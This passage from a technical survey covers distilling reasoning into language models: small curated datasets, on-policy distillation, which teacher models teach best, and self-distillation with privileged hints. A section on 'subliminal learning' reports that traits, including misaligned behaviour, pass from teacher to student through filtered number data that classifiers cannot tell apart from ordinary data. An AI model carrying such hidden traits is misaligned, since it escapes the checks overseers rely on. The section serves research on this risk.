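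In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same student on only 800 examples. They started from tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. From the rest, they kept the 2,125 problems that a 32B model distilled from R1 solved between one and three times in 32 attempts. R1, the same distilled 32B model and Alibaba's QwQ-32B then wrote solutions. A simple formula ranked these by length and by how often they used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore".

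Ye and colleagues report a rise on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 63.3%. *s1* reports a starting score 10 points higher for the same model, so differences of this size between the two projects mean little. In Ye and colleagues' own tests, training on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts dataset, with solutions by R1, gave 50.2%. Training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, an older collection with more conventional solutions, lowered the score from 16.5% to 6.5%.

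Strong models did most of the work of building the 800-example dataset. They wrote every solution, and the models' failures determined which questions were hard enough to include. The dataset's size understates this help because it doesn't count the outputs that the researchers generated and threw away.

### Does a small dataset teach reasoning?

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their student model could already reason after pretraining and that the 1,000 examples "just" activated this ability. Ye and colleagues similarly claim that if a model has enough knowledge, a few good demonstrations can show it how to use that knowledge.

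There is decent evidence that the student mainly learns a process of reasoning rather than new mathematical facts. The *s1* examples contain 4.7 million tokens, which can't cover much mathematics compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions as correct, and the researchers kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. If the student were mainly learning mathematical facts, the errors should have hurt it more.

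An earlier version of *LIMO* tested the role of pretraining more directly by training two 32B Qwen models of the same design on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5, which had been pretrained on much better mathematical data, scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, while the older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0%.

Training on far more data made little difference at the 32B size. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced Gemini's solutions to their 1,000 questions with R1's. The resulting model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek's 32B student, which had trained on 800 times as many examples.

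Smaller student models seem to need much more training data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) built a series of public reasoning datasets and trained a 7B Qwen model on each.

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | about 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

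Besides changing the size, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to improve the questions, the sampling and the choice of teacher. QwQ-32B generated the solutions in the final dataset, OpenThoughts3. The resulting model averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, 12.4 points more than DeepSeek's 7B student. Training the same 7B starting model on OpenThoughts3 also gave better results than training it on the small *LIMO* and *s1* datasets.

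Taking up to 16 solutions per question from the teacher was an effective way to enlarge the dataset, but none of the methods tried for filtering out bad solutions brought a significant improvement. STaR and ReST depend on their filters, but a strong teacher's text already differs from what the student would write, so the student can learn from it unfiltered.

A few examples can therefore get a capable 32B model to reason at length, while a 7B model gains a lot from seeing many more solutions. But the ability already in the base model may itself have come from a teacher, since developers increasingly include model-written text in pretraining. To address this, DeepSeek ran a separate test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have learned long reasoning from a reasoning model's outputs because it was released before the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024,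 compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Later base models may have learned from such outputs.

### When the student is the strongest model

Distillation from the 405B version of Llama 3.1 in 2024 made Meta's 8B and 70B models much better at programming, but training the 405B model on its own outputs did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and tests and used the results to find and correct errors. Those results gave the 405B model information that its own text did not contain.

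The mathematics of STaR's filter explains why unfiltered outputs are so unhelpful. Without the indicator for correct answers, the average training update on a model's own samples is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

When a model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, the updates cancel out on average because the output probabilities always add up to one. A finite batch leaves some random noise, which doesn't move the model in any useful direction. Sampling at a different temperature or changing the prompt breaks the cancellation, so unfiltered data can still have some effect, but it carries no information about which outputs were correct.

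In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unfiltered answers. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to the first noisy updates, which change the model slightly so that the fixed dataset no longer matches it and the errors build up.

### On-policy distillation

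Ordinary distillation has a related weakness. The student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no training in recovering from mistakes that the teacher would not make. In a long solution, one early mistake can lead to many more.

On-policy distillation has the student write and the teacher score. Each training step works like this:

1. The student writes several solutions to a question.
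2. The teacher reads them and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. It writes nothing.
3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

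$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_T(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $x_{1..t}$ is the text so far. This loss, the reverse divergence, averages over text the student writes and penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text instead minimises the forward divergence, which averages over what the teacher writes and penalises the student for missing things the teacher would write.

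In the baker solution that begins "4 × 6 = 26", if the student gave "26" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.001, the token's score is $\log(0.001/0.3)\approx-5.7$, a heavy penalty. The next step, "26 − 15 = 11", is correct given the mistake, so both models give "11" a high probability and its score is close to zero. GRPO would have given every token in this solution the same negative weight. A good teacher would also penalise "15 − 3 = 12" at its first step, although an answer key would accept it. But this method doesn't use an answer key, so if the teacher is wrong, the student learns the error.

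In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so the student can't learn a strategy it never tries. Thinking Machines Lab therefore began with ordinary distillation, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%.

The company estimates that ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%, with 9 times as much compute if the examples already existed and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them first. These figures depend on extending a trend well beyond the measured data. The compute figures also assume a 32B teacher, but the company used Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model of the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better.

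Alibaba's Qwen team had reported a similar result, starting from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. By 2026, the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 had also added on-policy distillation to their training.

In its most direct comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Training the copy also used shorter outputs and smaller batches, so it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

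The teacher here was no larger than the student and had only learned better ways to use the same base model. Reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for such strategies, and a student can copy them without repeating the search. The teacher still has to go through that search first, so only the student's training takes less compute.

### Comparisons from 2026

Compute per training step explains little of this difference. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), GRPO and on-policy distillation need the same number of passes through a model per update, and a slightly larger teacher adds little compute. In an experiment with a 4B student and an 8B teacher, combining distillation with reinforcement learning soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student learned to write shorter solutions like its teacher's.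 A teacher therefore saves compute mostly by reducing the number of steps and the length of outputs.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model more than distillation does. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary distillation on Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma models, using the same questions and prompts for both methods on each base model. Every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved more with reinforcement learning.

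The two experiments held different things constant, so this result does not necessarily contradict DeepSeek's. The 2026 students made only one pass through the teacher's solutions to a limited set of questions, while reinforcement learning kept generating new attempts at the same questions. DeepSeek's students had 800,000 samples. The 2026 comparison also did not equalise compute, so it shows which method improved the students more with the same questions, not which needed less compute.

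Standard reinforcement learning may also be a needlessly expensive baseline. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) introduced ReasonMaxxer, which samples solutions from the base model once and trains a small add-on to the network by contrasting them. It matched or beat models trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen and Mistral base models. Its training cost averaged under $10, compared with $100 to $100,000 for reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the base model already has. If a model can get the same gains this cheaply from its own solutions, a 50-fold saving over standard reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the model needs a teacher.

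## Is the strongest available model the best teacher?

A weaker model is quite often a better teacher than the strongest one available, which developers usually choose. This is either because the weaker model's text is closer to what the student would write itself or because the same budget buys many more solutions from it.

### Nineteen teachers and one set of instructions

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then fine-tuned five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers. (This is a different team from the one behind WizardLM.) Each fine-tuned model, or student, answered two sets of user requests, and GPT judges compared its answers with those of GPT-4 models. A student's score is the average percentage of comparisons it won.

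The researchers repeated part of the test with a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Teacher family | Student's score, by size of teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 13.7; 7B: 21.6; 14B: 21.1; 32B: 20.1; 72B: 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 14.3; 70B: 17.9; 405B: 16.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 17.5; 9B: 24.0; 27B: 25.0 |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern the "Larger Models' Paradox", a name that is a bit too strong. The largest Qwen2.5 model was by far the best teacher here, and also the best in its family for four of the five smaller students. The 70B Llama did beat the 405B one for four of those five students, but always by less than a point. Model family mattered more than size. Llama-3.1-8B learned much more from a 9B Gemma than from a Llama 45 times as large.

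GPT-4 did worst in a separate comparison of seven teachers. A 4B student scored 5.7 when trained on GPT-4's answers and 16.2 when trained on those of the 72B Qwen. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short to score well with the judges. If so, the ranking partly measures which teacher passes on a style that GPT judges rate highly. The study has no tests with an answer key to separate style from ability.

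The researchers' explanation is compatibility, meaning that some teachers' text is too hard for small students to learn from. Two of the five students, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, did learn most from instruction-tuned versions of themselves. But for Qwen2-1.5B, its own tuned version was the second-worst of the nineteen teachers, so similarity is not much use if the teacher's answers are poor.

To predict the best teacher without training on every dataset, Xu and colleagues combine quality and compatibility in one score, the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward:

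$$\text{CAR}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}.$$

Here $r$ is a reward model's average score for the teacher's answers, $L$ is the untrained student's average loss on them, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 3, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, while another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.8. Their CAR scores are 10/4 = 2.5 and 9/3.4 ≈ 2.65, so the second teacher scores higher despite its lower reward.

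CAR ranked the teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual results, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reward alone reached 0.87. With a weaker reward model, CAR averaged 0.798 and the reward alone 0.804. The loss term therefore added very little. Experiments on mathematics provide better evidence for compatibility.

### Small students and long reasoning

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. One comparison used two 32B teachers, QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short solutions. The other compared a 72B teacher with a 3B one. The table shows how many points each student gained or lost, averaged over five mathematics tests, by learning from the long reasoning rather than the short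 solutions, or from the larger teacher rather than the smaller one.

| Student | Long instead of short reasoning | 72B instead of 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Long reasoning hurt every student model up to 3B parameters and helped every larger one, and four Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence against large teachers is weaker. One extra correct answer on AIME, one of the five tests, moves the average by 0.7 points, so the differences of −0.8 and +0.3 mean almost nothing.

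Li and colleagues suspect that small students struggle with long reasoning mostly because they lack knowledge of the subject, rather than because of their size. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long reasoning than the general 1.5B model. Mixing long and short examples also helped. The 3B Qwen student averaged 40.3% with long reasoning and 43.4% with short, but 45.9% when one-fifth of its examples were long and the rest short.

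Stronger reasoning models are not always better teachers for 7B students. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers while building OpenThoughts3, using 31,600 examples from each. DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But when both teachers solved the same mathematics questions, a student trained on QwQ's solutions averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for one trained on R1's. Training on solutions from a third, smaller teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gave an average of only 30.6%, so smaller teachers are not always better.

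*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) again found that the model with the best benchmark scores was not necessarily the best teacher, this time for training agents, which are models that complete multi-step tasks on a computer.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*. They had eleven reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five base models on each set of solutions, and averaged three runs for each teacher-student pair. The table shows some of their results as average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

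| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
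| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 18.2 |

The strongest teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, was not the best for any of the five students. R1 was close to the best for the 14B Qwen and the Llama student, but 4 to 5 points behind the best for the two smallest students in the table. The 4B teacher did almost as well as any other for the 14B student, so large students do not necessarily need large teachers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was a poor teacher for all five students despite its high score.

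### Why unfamiliar text is harder to learn

The surprisal of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives it. The student would be very unlikely to write a solution full of high-surprisal tokens.

Fine-tuning on a token raises the student's score for it in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives that token. At a probability of 0.99, the student learns almost nothing. At 0.001, the increase is close to its maximum, but the student probably lacks the knowledge that makes that token the sensible next step. A few thousand examples may teach it that such tokens occur but not when they are useful. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when training on long reasoning or on a larger teacher's text mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But".

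By this reasoning, the best text should be neither too familiar nor too strange, and Yang and colleagues found roughly this with the Qwen2.5-7B student. Solutions from the teacher Magistral-Small had an average surprisal of 0.55 and brought the student to 47.6%. Qwen3-8B's solutions had a surprisal of 0.65 and brought it to 52.0%. GPT-OSS-20B's solutions had the highest surprisal in the comparison, 1.36, and brought it to only 42.7%.

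Surprisal alone can't tell useful new text from text that simply doesn't suit the student. Yang and colleagues therefore also look at each token's rank, which is 1 for the student's most probable token, 2 for the next, and so on. Their Rank-Surprisal Ratio is

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \text{rank}_k}{\sum_k -\log p_k},$$

where the sums run over the tokens of a solution. Lower is better. Take three invented tokens:

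- A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 1/0.105 ≈ 9.5. The student would have written it anyway.
- A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of 2/2.30 ≈ 0.9. The student considered it but would usually have written something else.
- A token with probability 0.001 and rank 50 has a ratio of 50/6.91 ≈ 7.2. It is foreign to the student.

The ratio is best in the middle case. Its rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86 in absolute value, which is good evidence that a suitable teacher offers alternatives the student could plausibly produce but usually wouldn't. But the study covers only mathematics, and four of the five students were Qwen models.

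### Buying more solutions from a cheaper model

Researchers usually compare teachers by giving each one the same number of attempts, but a large model uses more compute per attempt. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead gave two teachers the same amount of compute.

A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to write one token. If both models write solutions of the same length, then

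$$\frac{\text{samples from the small model}}{\text{samples from the large model}}=\frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}.$$

Gemma2-27B has three times as many parameters as Gemma2-9B, so a 500-token solution takes about 27 trillion operations with the larger model and 9 trillion with the smaller one. Generating ten solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH problems with the 27B model therefore takes about $2\times10^{18}$ operations, the same as generating thirty per problem with the 9B model.

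Three attempts by a small model can easily be more likely to solve a problem than one attempt by a large model. Suppose the large model solves a problem 30% of the time and the small one 20%. Three independent attempts by the small model then succeed at least once with probability $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. With three attempts, the small model needs a success rate of only about 11% per attempt to match the large model's 30%.

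Bansal and colleagues used an answer key to remove wrong answers, then fine-tuned three Gemma models on what remained. The table compares data from the 9B model, and the students trained on it, with their 27B counterparts on MATH. All figures are relative, so a 6% gain for a student that scores 30% is 1.8 percentage points.

| Measure | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
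| Coverage (problems solved at least once) | +11% | +6% |
| Diversity (different correct solutions per problem) | +86% | +125% |
| Accuracy of a 7B student | +6.0% | +5.8% |
| Accuracy of the 9B model as student | +3.8% | +2.0% |
| Accuracy of the 27B model as student | +5.8% | +4.3% |

The last row is the most surprising, since the 27B model improved more by training on a weaker model's solutions than by training on its own solutions. On GSM8K the gains were smaller, at most 4.2%, and at the higher budget the 9B model learned equally well from both datasets.

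The weaker model produced more false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning. People who read 50 solutions from each model found the rate about 7% higher for the 9B model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. With so few solutions the difference could be chance, though a check of 500 solutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a similar trend. The extra false positives didn't seem to harm the student models. Those trained on the 9B model's solutions reached correct answers by bad reasoning no more often than those trained on the 27B model's.

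Comparing models at equal cost can favor the cheaper one even more. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost $10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and $0.30 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one Pro solution cost as much as 35 from Flash. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once in 35 attempts, while Pro solved 61.1% in one. Students trained on the Flash data did 11% to 32% better than those trained on the Pro data. Students trained on five Flash solutions per problem, which cost about a seventh as much as one Pro solution, also did better than those trained on the Pro data.

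### When the stronger teacher wins

ReST^EM seems to contradict this. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L than from its own. Just one PaLM 2-L solution per question worked better than the human-written solutions, even though those covered more questions.

But Singh and colleagues did not equalise compute, so the larger model used more of it to generate its data. They think its solutions helped because it had solved more of the questions, and Bansal and colleagues give the same reason for the weaker Gemma model's success. When Bansal and colleagues took only one solution per problem from each Gemma model, the 27B model became the better teacher. The 7B student also learned more from the 27B model at the higher budget on a programming task, where both Gemma models solved about the same share of problems.

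Answer checking also matters, because extra samples bring extra mistakes. Without an answer key, more than 65% of the solutions from either Gemma model were wrong, and students trained on the 27B model's data did slightly better. They still did better after a language model judged the solutions and cut the share of wrong ones to about 25%. The Gemini models made fewer mistakes, and Flash remained the better choice of the two. But with no checking at all, the 7B and 9B students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

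Together, these results favor a cheaper teacher when an answer key can filter out its mistakes and the teacher solves most of the problems at least some of the time. A stronger teacher is worth paying for when nobody can check the answers, as in WizardLM, or when the problems are too hard for the cheaper one. A student below about 3B parameters probably needs mostly short solutions, whichever teacher writes them.

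The compute comparison assumes that all solutions are equally long, so it needs adjusting for reasoning models. On competition problems, R1's solutions were about twelve times as long as GPT-4o's. At that ratio, one solution from a 4B reasoning model takes about as much compute as one from a conventional 50B model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A similar teacher may also pass on things that nobody intended. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the basic experiment:

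1. Instruct a model to love owls, for example. This model is the teacher.
2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Remove every output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the copy for its favorite animal.

In many cases, the copy names the teacher's animal more often than a control model does, although it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also reported the effect for misaligned behavior, and when the training data was code or written reasoning.

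The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher, a model from a different family. Afterwards, the student named cats in 1.2% of its answers, dogs in 5.2% and tigers in 2.6%, all below its rates before training.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\varepsilon\Delta$ to them. The teacher's outputs on number sequences then shift by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to small parameter changes. If the student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$.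 The overlap of this movement with the trait is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

So imitating the teacher on numbers can move the student towards the trait but not away from it. A student from another family has a different $J$, so overlap isn't guaranteed. The real experiments are more complicated, because the trait usually comes from an instruction and the student trains only on sampled text.

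In 2026, Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but found it weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. A Qwen student trained on data from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did. Sequences of chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

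In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning depended on the fine-tuning method. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and its rank sets how much the add-on can change. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

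These failures show that the effect is fragile, but they don't rule it out in practice. The best rank varied by animal, and van der Weijden and colleagues used only one, so Ministral might behave differently at another rank. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. Researchers can no longer use that service to repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments.

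Filtering may fail because the data may contain nothing visible to remove. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance (0.53, where 0.50 is guessing). Checking solutions against an answer key wouldn't help either, since a correct solution can carry a preference as easily as a wrong one. STaR and ReST^EM create the conditions for this transfer in every round, because the original model trains on data generated by a fine-tuned copy of itself.

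Using the teacher only as a judge may not prevent its traits from passing to the student. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students with GRPO on a language model's scores and found that traits transferred in 17 of 48 experimental conditions, including some where the student wrote only numbers. Most conditions showed no clear transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also cites work in which hidden traits spread through the selection of training examples, which is what a filter does.

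Choosing a teacher from another model family seems to be the simplest protection when the teacher writes the text, but text from a distant family is often harder for the student to learn from.

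## Can a model teach itself by looking at the answer first?

The teacher most similar to a model is the model itself, but it can teach something only if it is given information that it lacks as a student. STaR did this in 2022 by marking the correct answer in the prompt and asking the model for a rationale. Several methods from 2026 apply the same idea to single tokens.

These methods run one model as two copies. The student copy gets only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher copy also gets privileged information, such as a worked solution or an error message, and computes the probability it would have given each token of the attempt. The student copy then trains towards those probabilities. This is on-policy distillation with the privileged information replacing a stronger teacher.

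### On-Policy Self-Distillation

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) for mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each training step works like this:

1. The student copy gets a problem and writes one attempt.
2. The teacher copy gets the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way after understanding the reference. It writes nothing. The software places the student's attempt after this prompt, and the teacher copy computes its probabilities for the next token at every position.
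3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher copy keeps the parameters that the model had before training, which makes training more stable. For a problem $x$ and an attempt $\hat y$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},$$

where $n$ runs over the positions in the attempt and $v$ over every token in the vocabulary. $p_S$ is the student's probability given the problem and the attempt so far, and $p_T$ is the teacher's probability given the reference solution as well. The inner sum is the forward KL divergence.

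STaR keeps or discards whole solutions, while OPSD corrects each token separately, so the model can learn from a failed attempt. OPSD also never trains on text the model wrote while looking at the hint.

### The baker's problem, token by token

Suppose the student copy writes "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 15 = 9. Answer: 9", leaving out the last three rolls. The teacher copy has a reference solution that continues with 9 + 3 = 12. Both copies give high probabilities to "24" and to the first "9", so those tokens hardly change. They disagree about what should follow "24 − 15 = 9." (the probabilities are invented):

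| Next token | Student copy | Teacher copy | Log of the ratio | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer" | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.6 | Lowered |
| "Then" | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.5 | Raised |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.9 | Lowered |

Training raises the probability of "Then" even though the student never wrote it, because the loss compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary. After "Answer:", training would also lower the probability of "9" and raise that of "12".

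The first number in the false positive "15 − 3 = 12" would probably become less likely, since the reference solution starts with the trays. But if the hint were only the answer 12, it would do much less to steer the teacher copy toward another start.

The last row shows a possible problem. A student that writes "Wait" might go on to find the three extra rolls. The teacher copy already has that information, so it gives "Wait" almost no probability.

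### Clipping and results

Zhao and colleagues found that style words such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore" produced much larger divergences than mathematical tokens. For a 1.7B model with the settings they adopted, the averages were 0.85 and 0.14. To keep style from dominating the training, they cap each term of the inner sum at a value $\tau$:

$$\min\!\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\;\tau\right).$$

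Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, set $\tau$ to 0.05 when they reimplemented the method. Clipping prevented a collapse in the 1.7B model's accuracy, but it can remove useful corrections along with stylistic ones, because a capped term is constant and no longer pushes the model in any direction. In the baker example, the term for "Then" is 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.35, which is above the cap, so this useful correction would be lost.

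Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that developers can switch on or off. When it is on, the model reasons at length before it answers. Training worked best with thinking off for the student's attempts and on for the teacher copy. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with thinking on.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
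|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO only on the smallest model. The scores in the last column are inflated because they use the best checkpoint for each competition separately. OPSD's best single 4B checkpoint averaged 62.8%, about the same as GRPO's best.

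The savings in generated text are more impressive. OPSD used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, a limit 125 times as high in total. Within 100 steps, more than half of GRPO's batches gave no learning signal, because the attempts at each problem were either all right or all wrong. However, OPSD can collapse if training continues much beyond 100 steps.

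Zhao and colleagues reason that a model must be able to understand the reference solution to teach itself from it. Their results don't show a minimum model size, since the 1.7B model gained the most and they tested nothing smaller. Experiments with two related methods provide better evidence that size matters.

### Error messages, demonstrations and failed attempts

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which doesn't need a reference solution. The model attempts a task several times, and the teacher copy then gets feedback such as a runtime error or a failed test. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the teacher gets that attempt as a sample solution.

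In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the same model's predictions differ from the original program at only a few tokens, mainly those that set the end of the range.

On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2% and needed four times as many attempts to get there. The model trained on the same 131 problems, though with only half of the tests, so these scores don't show how well it would do on new problems. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% with only program output as feedback, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions and 48.3% with both.

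*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which mainly aims to teach a model something new without making it forget old skills. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees an expert's response to the same request. This demonstration can make the model a much better teacher. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with the matching demonstration.

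Shenfeld and colleagues also used SDFT to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. The model then answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. The student sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." even though it was given no text, a habit it had copied from the teacher copy, which was given the text.

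Both methods work better with larger models. SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3B parameters, but beat it by four points at 7B and seven at 14B. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its advantage with Qwen3 models grew with size. Small models seem less able to use the extra information in their prompts.

Self-Distillation Zero asks for the least information, just whether the model's own attempt was right. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, train the model in two phases:

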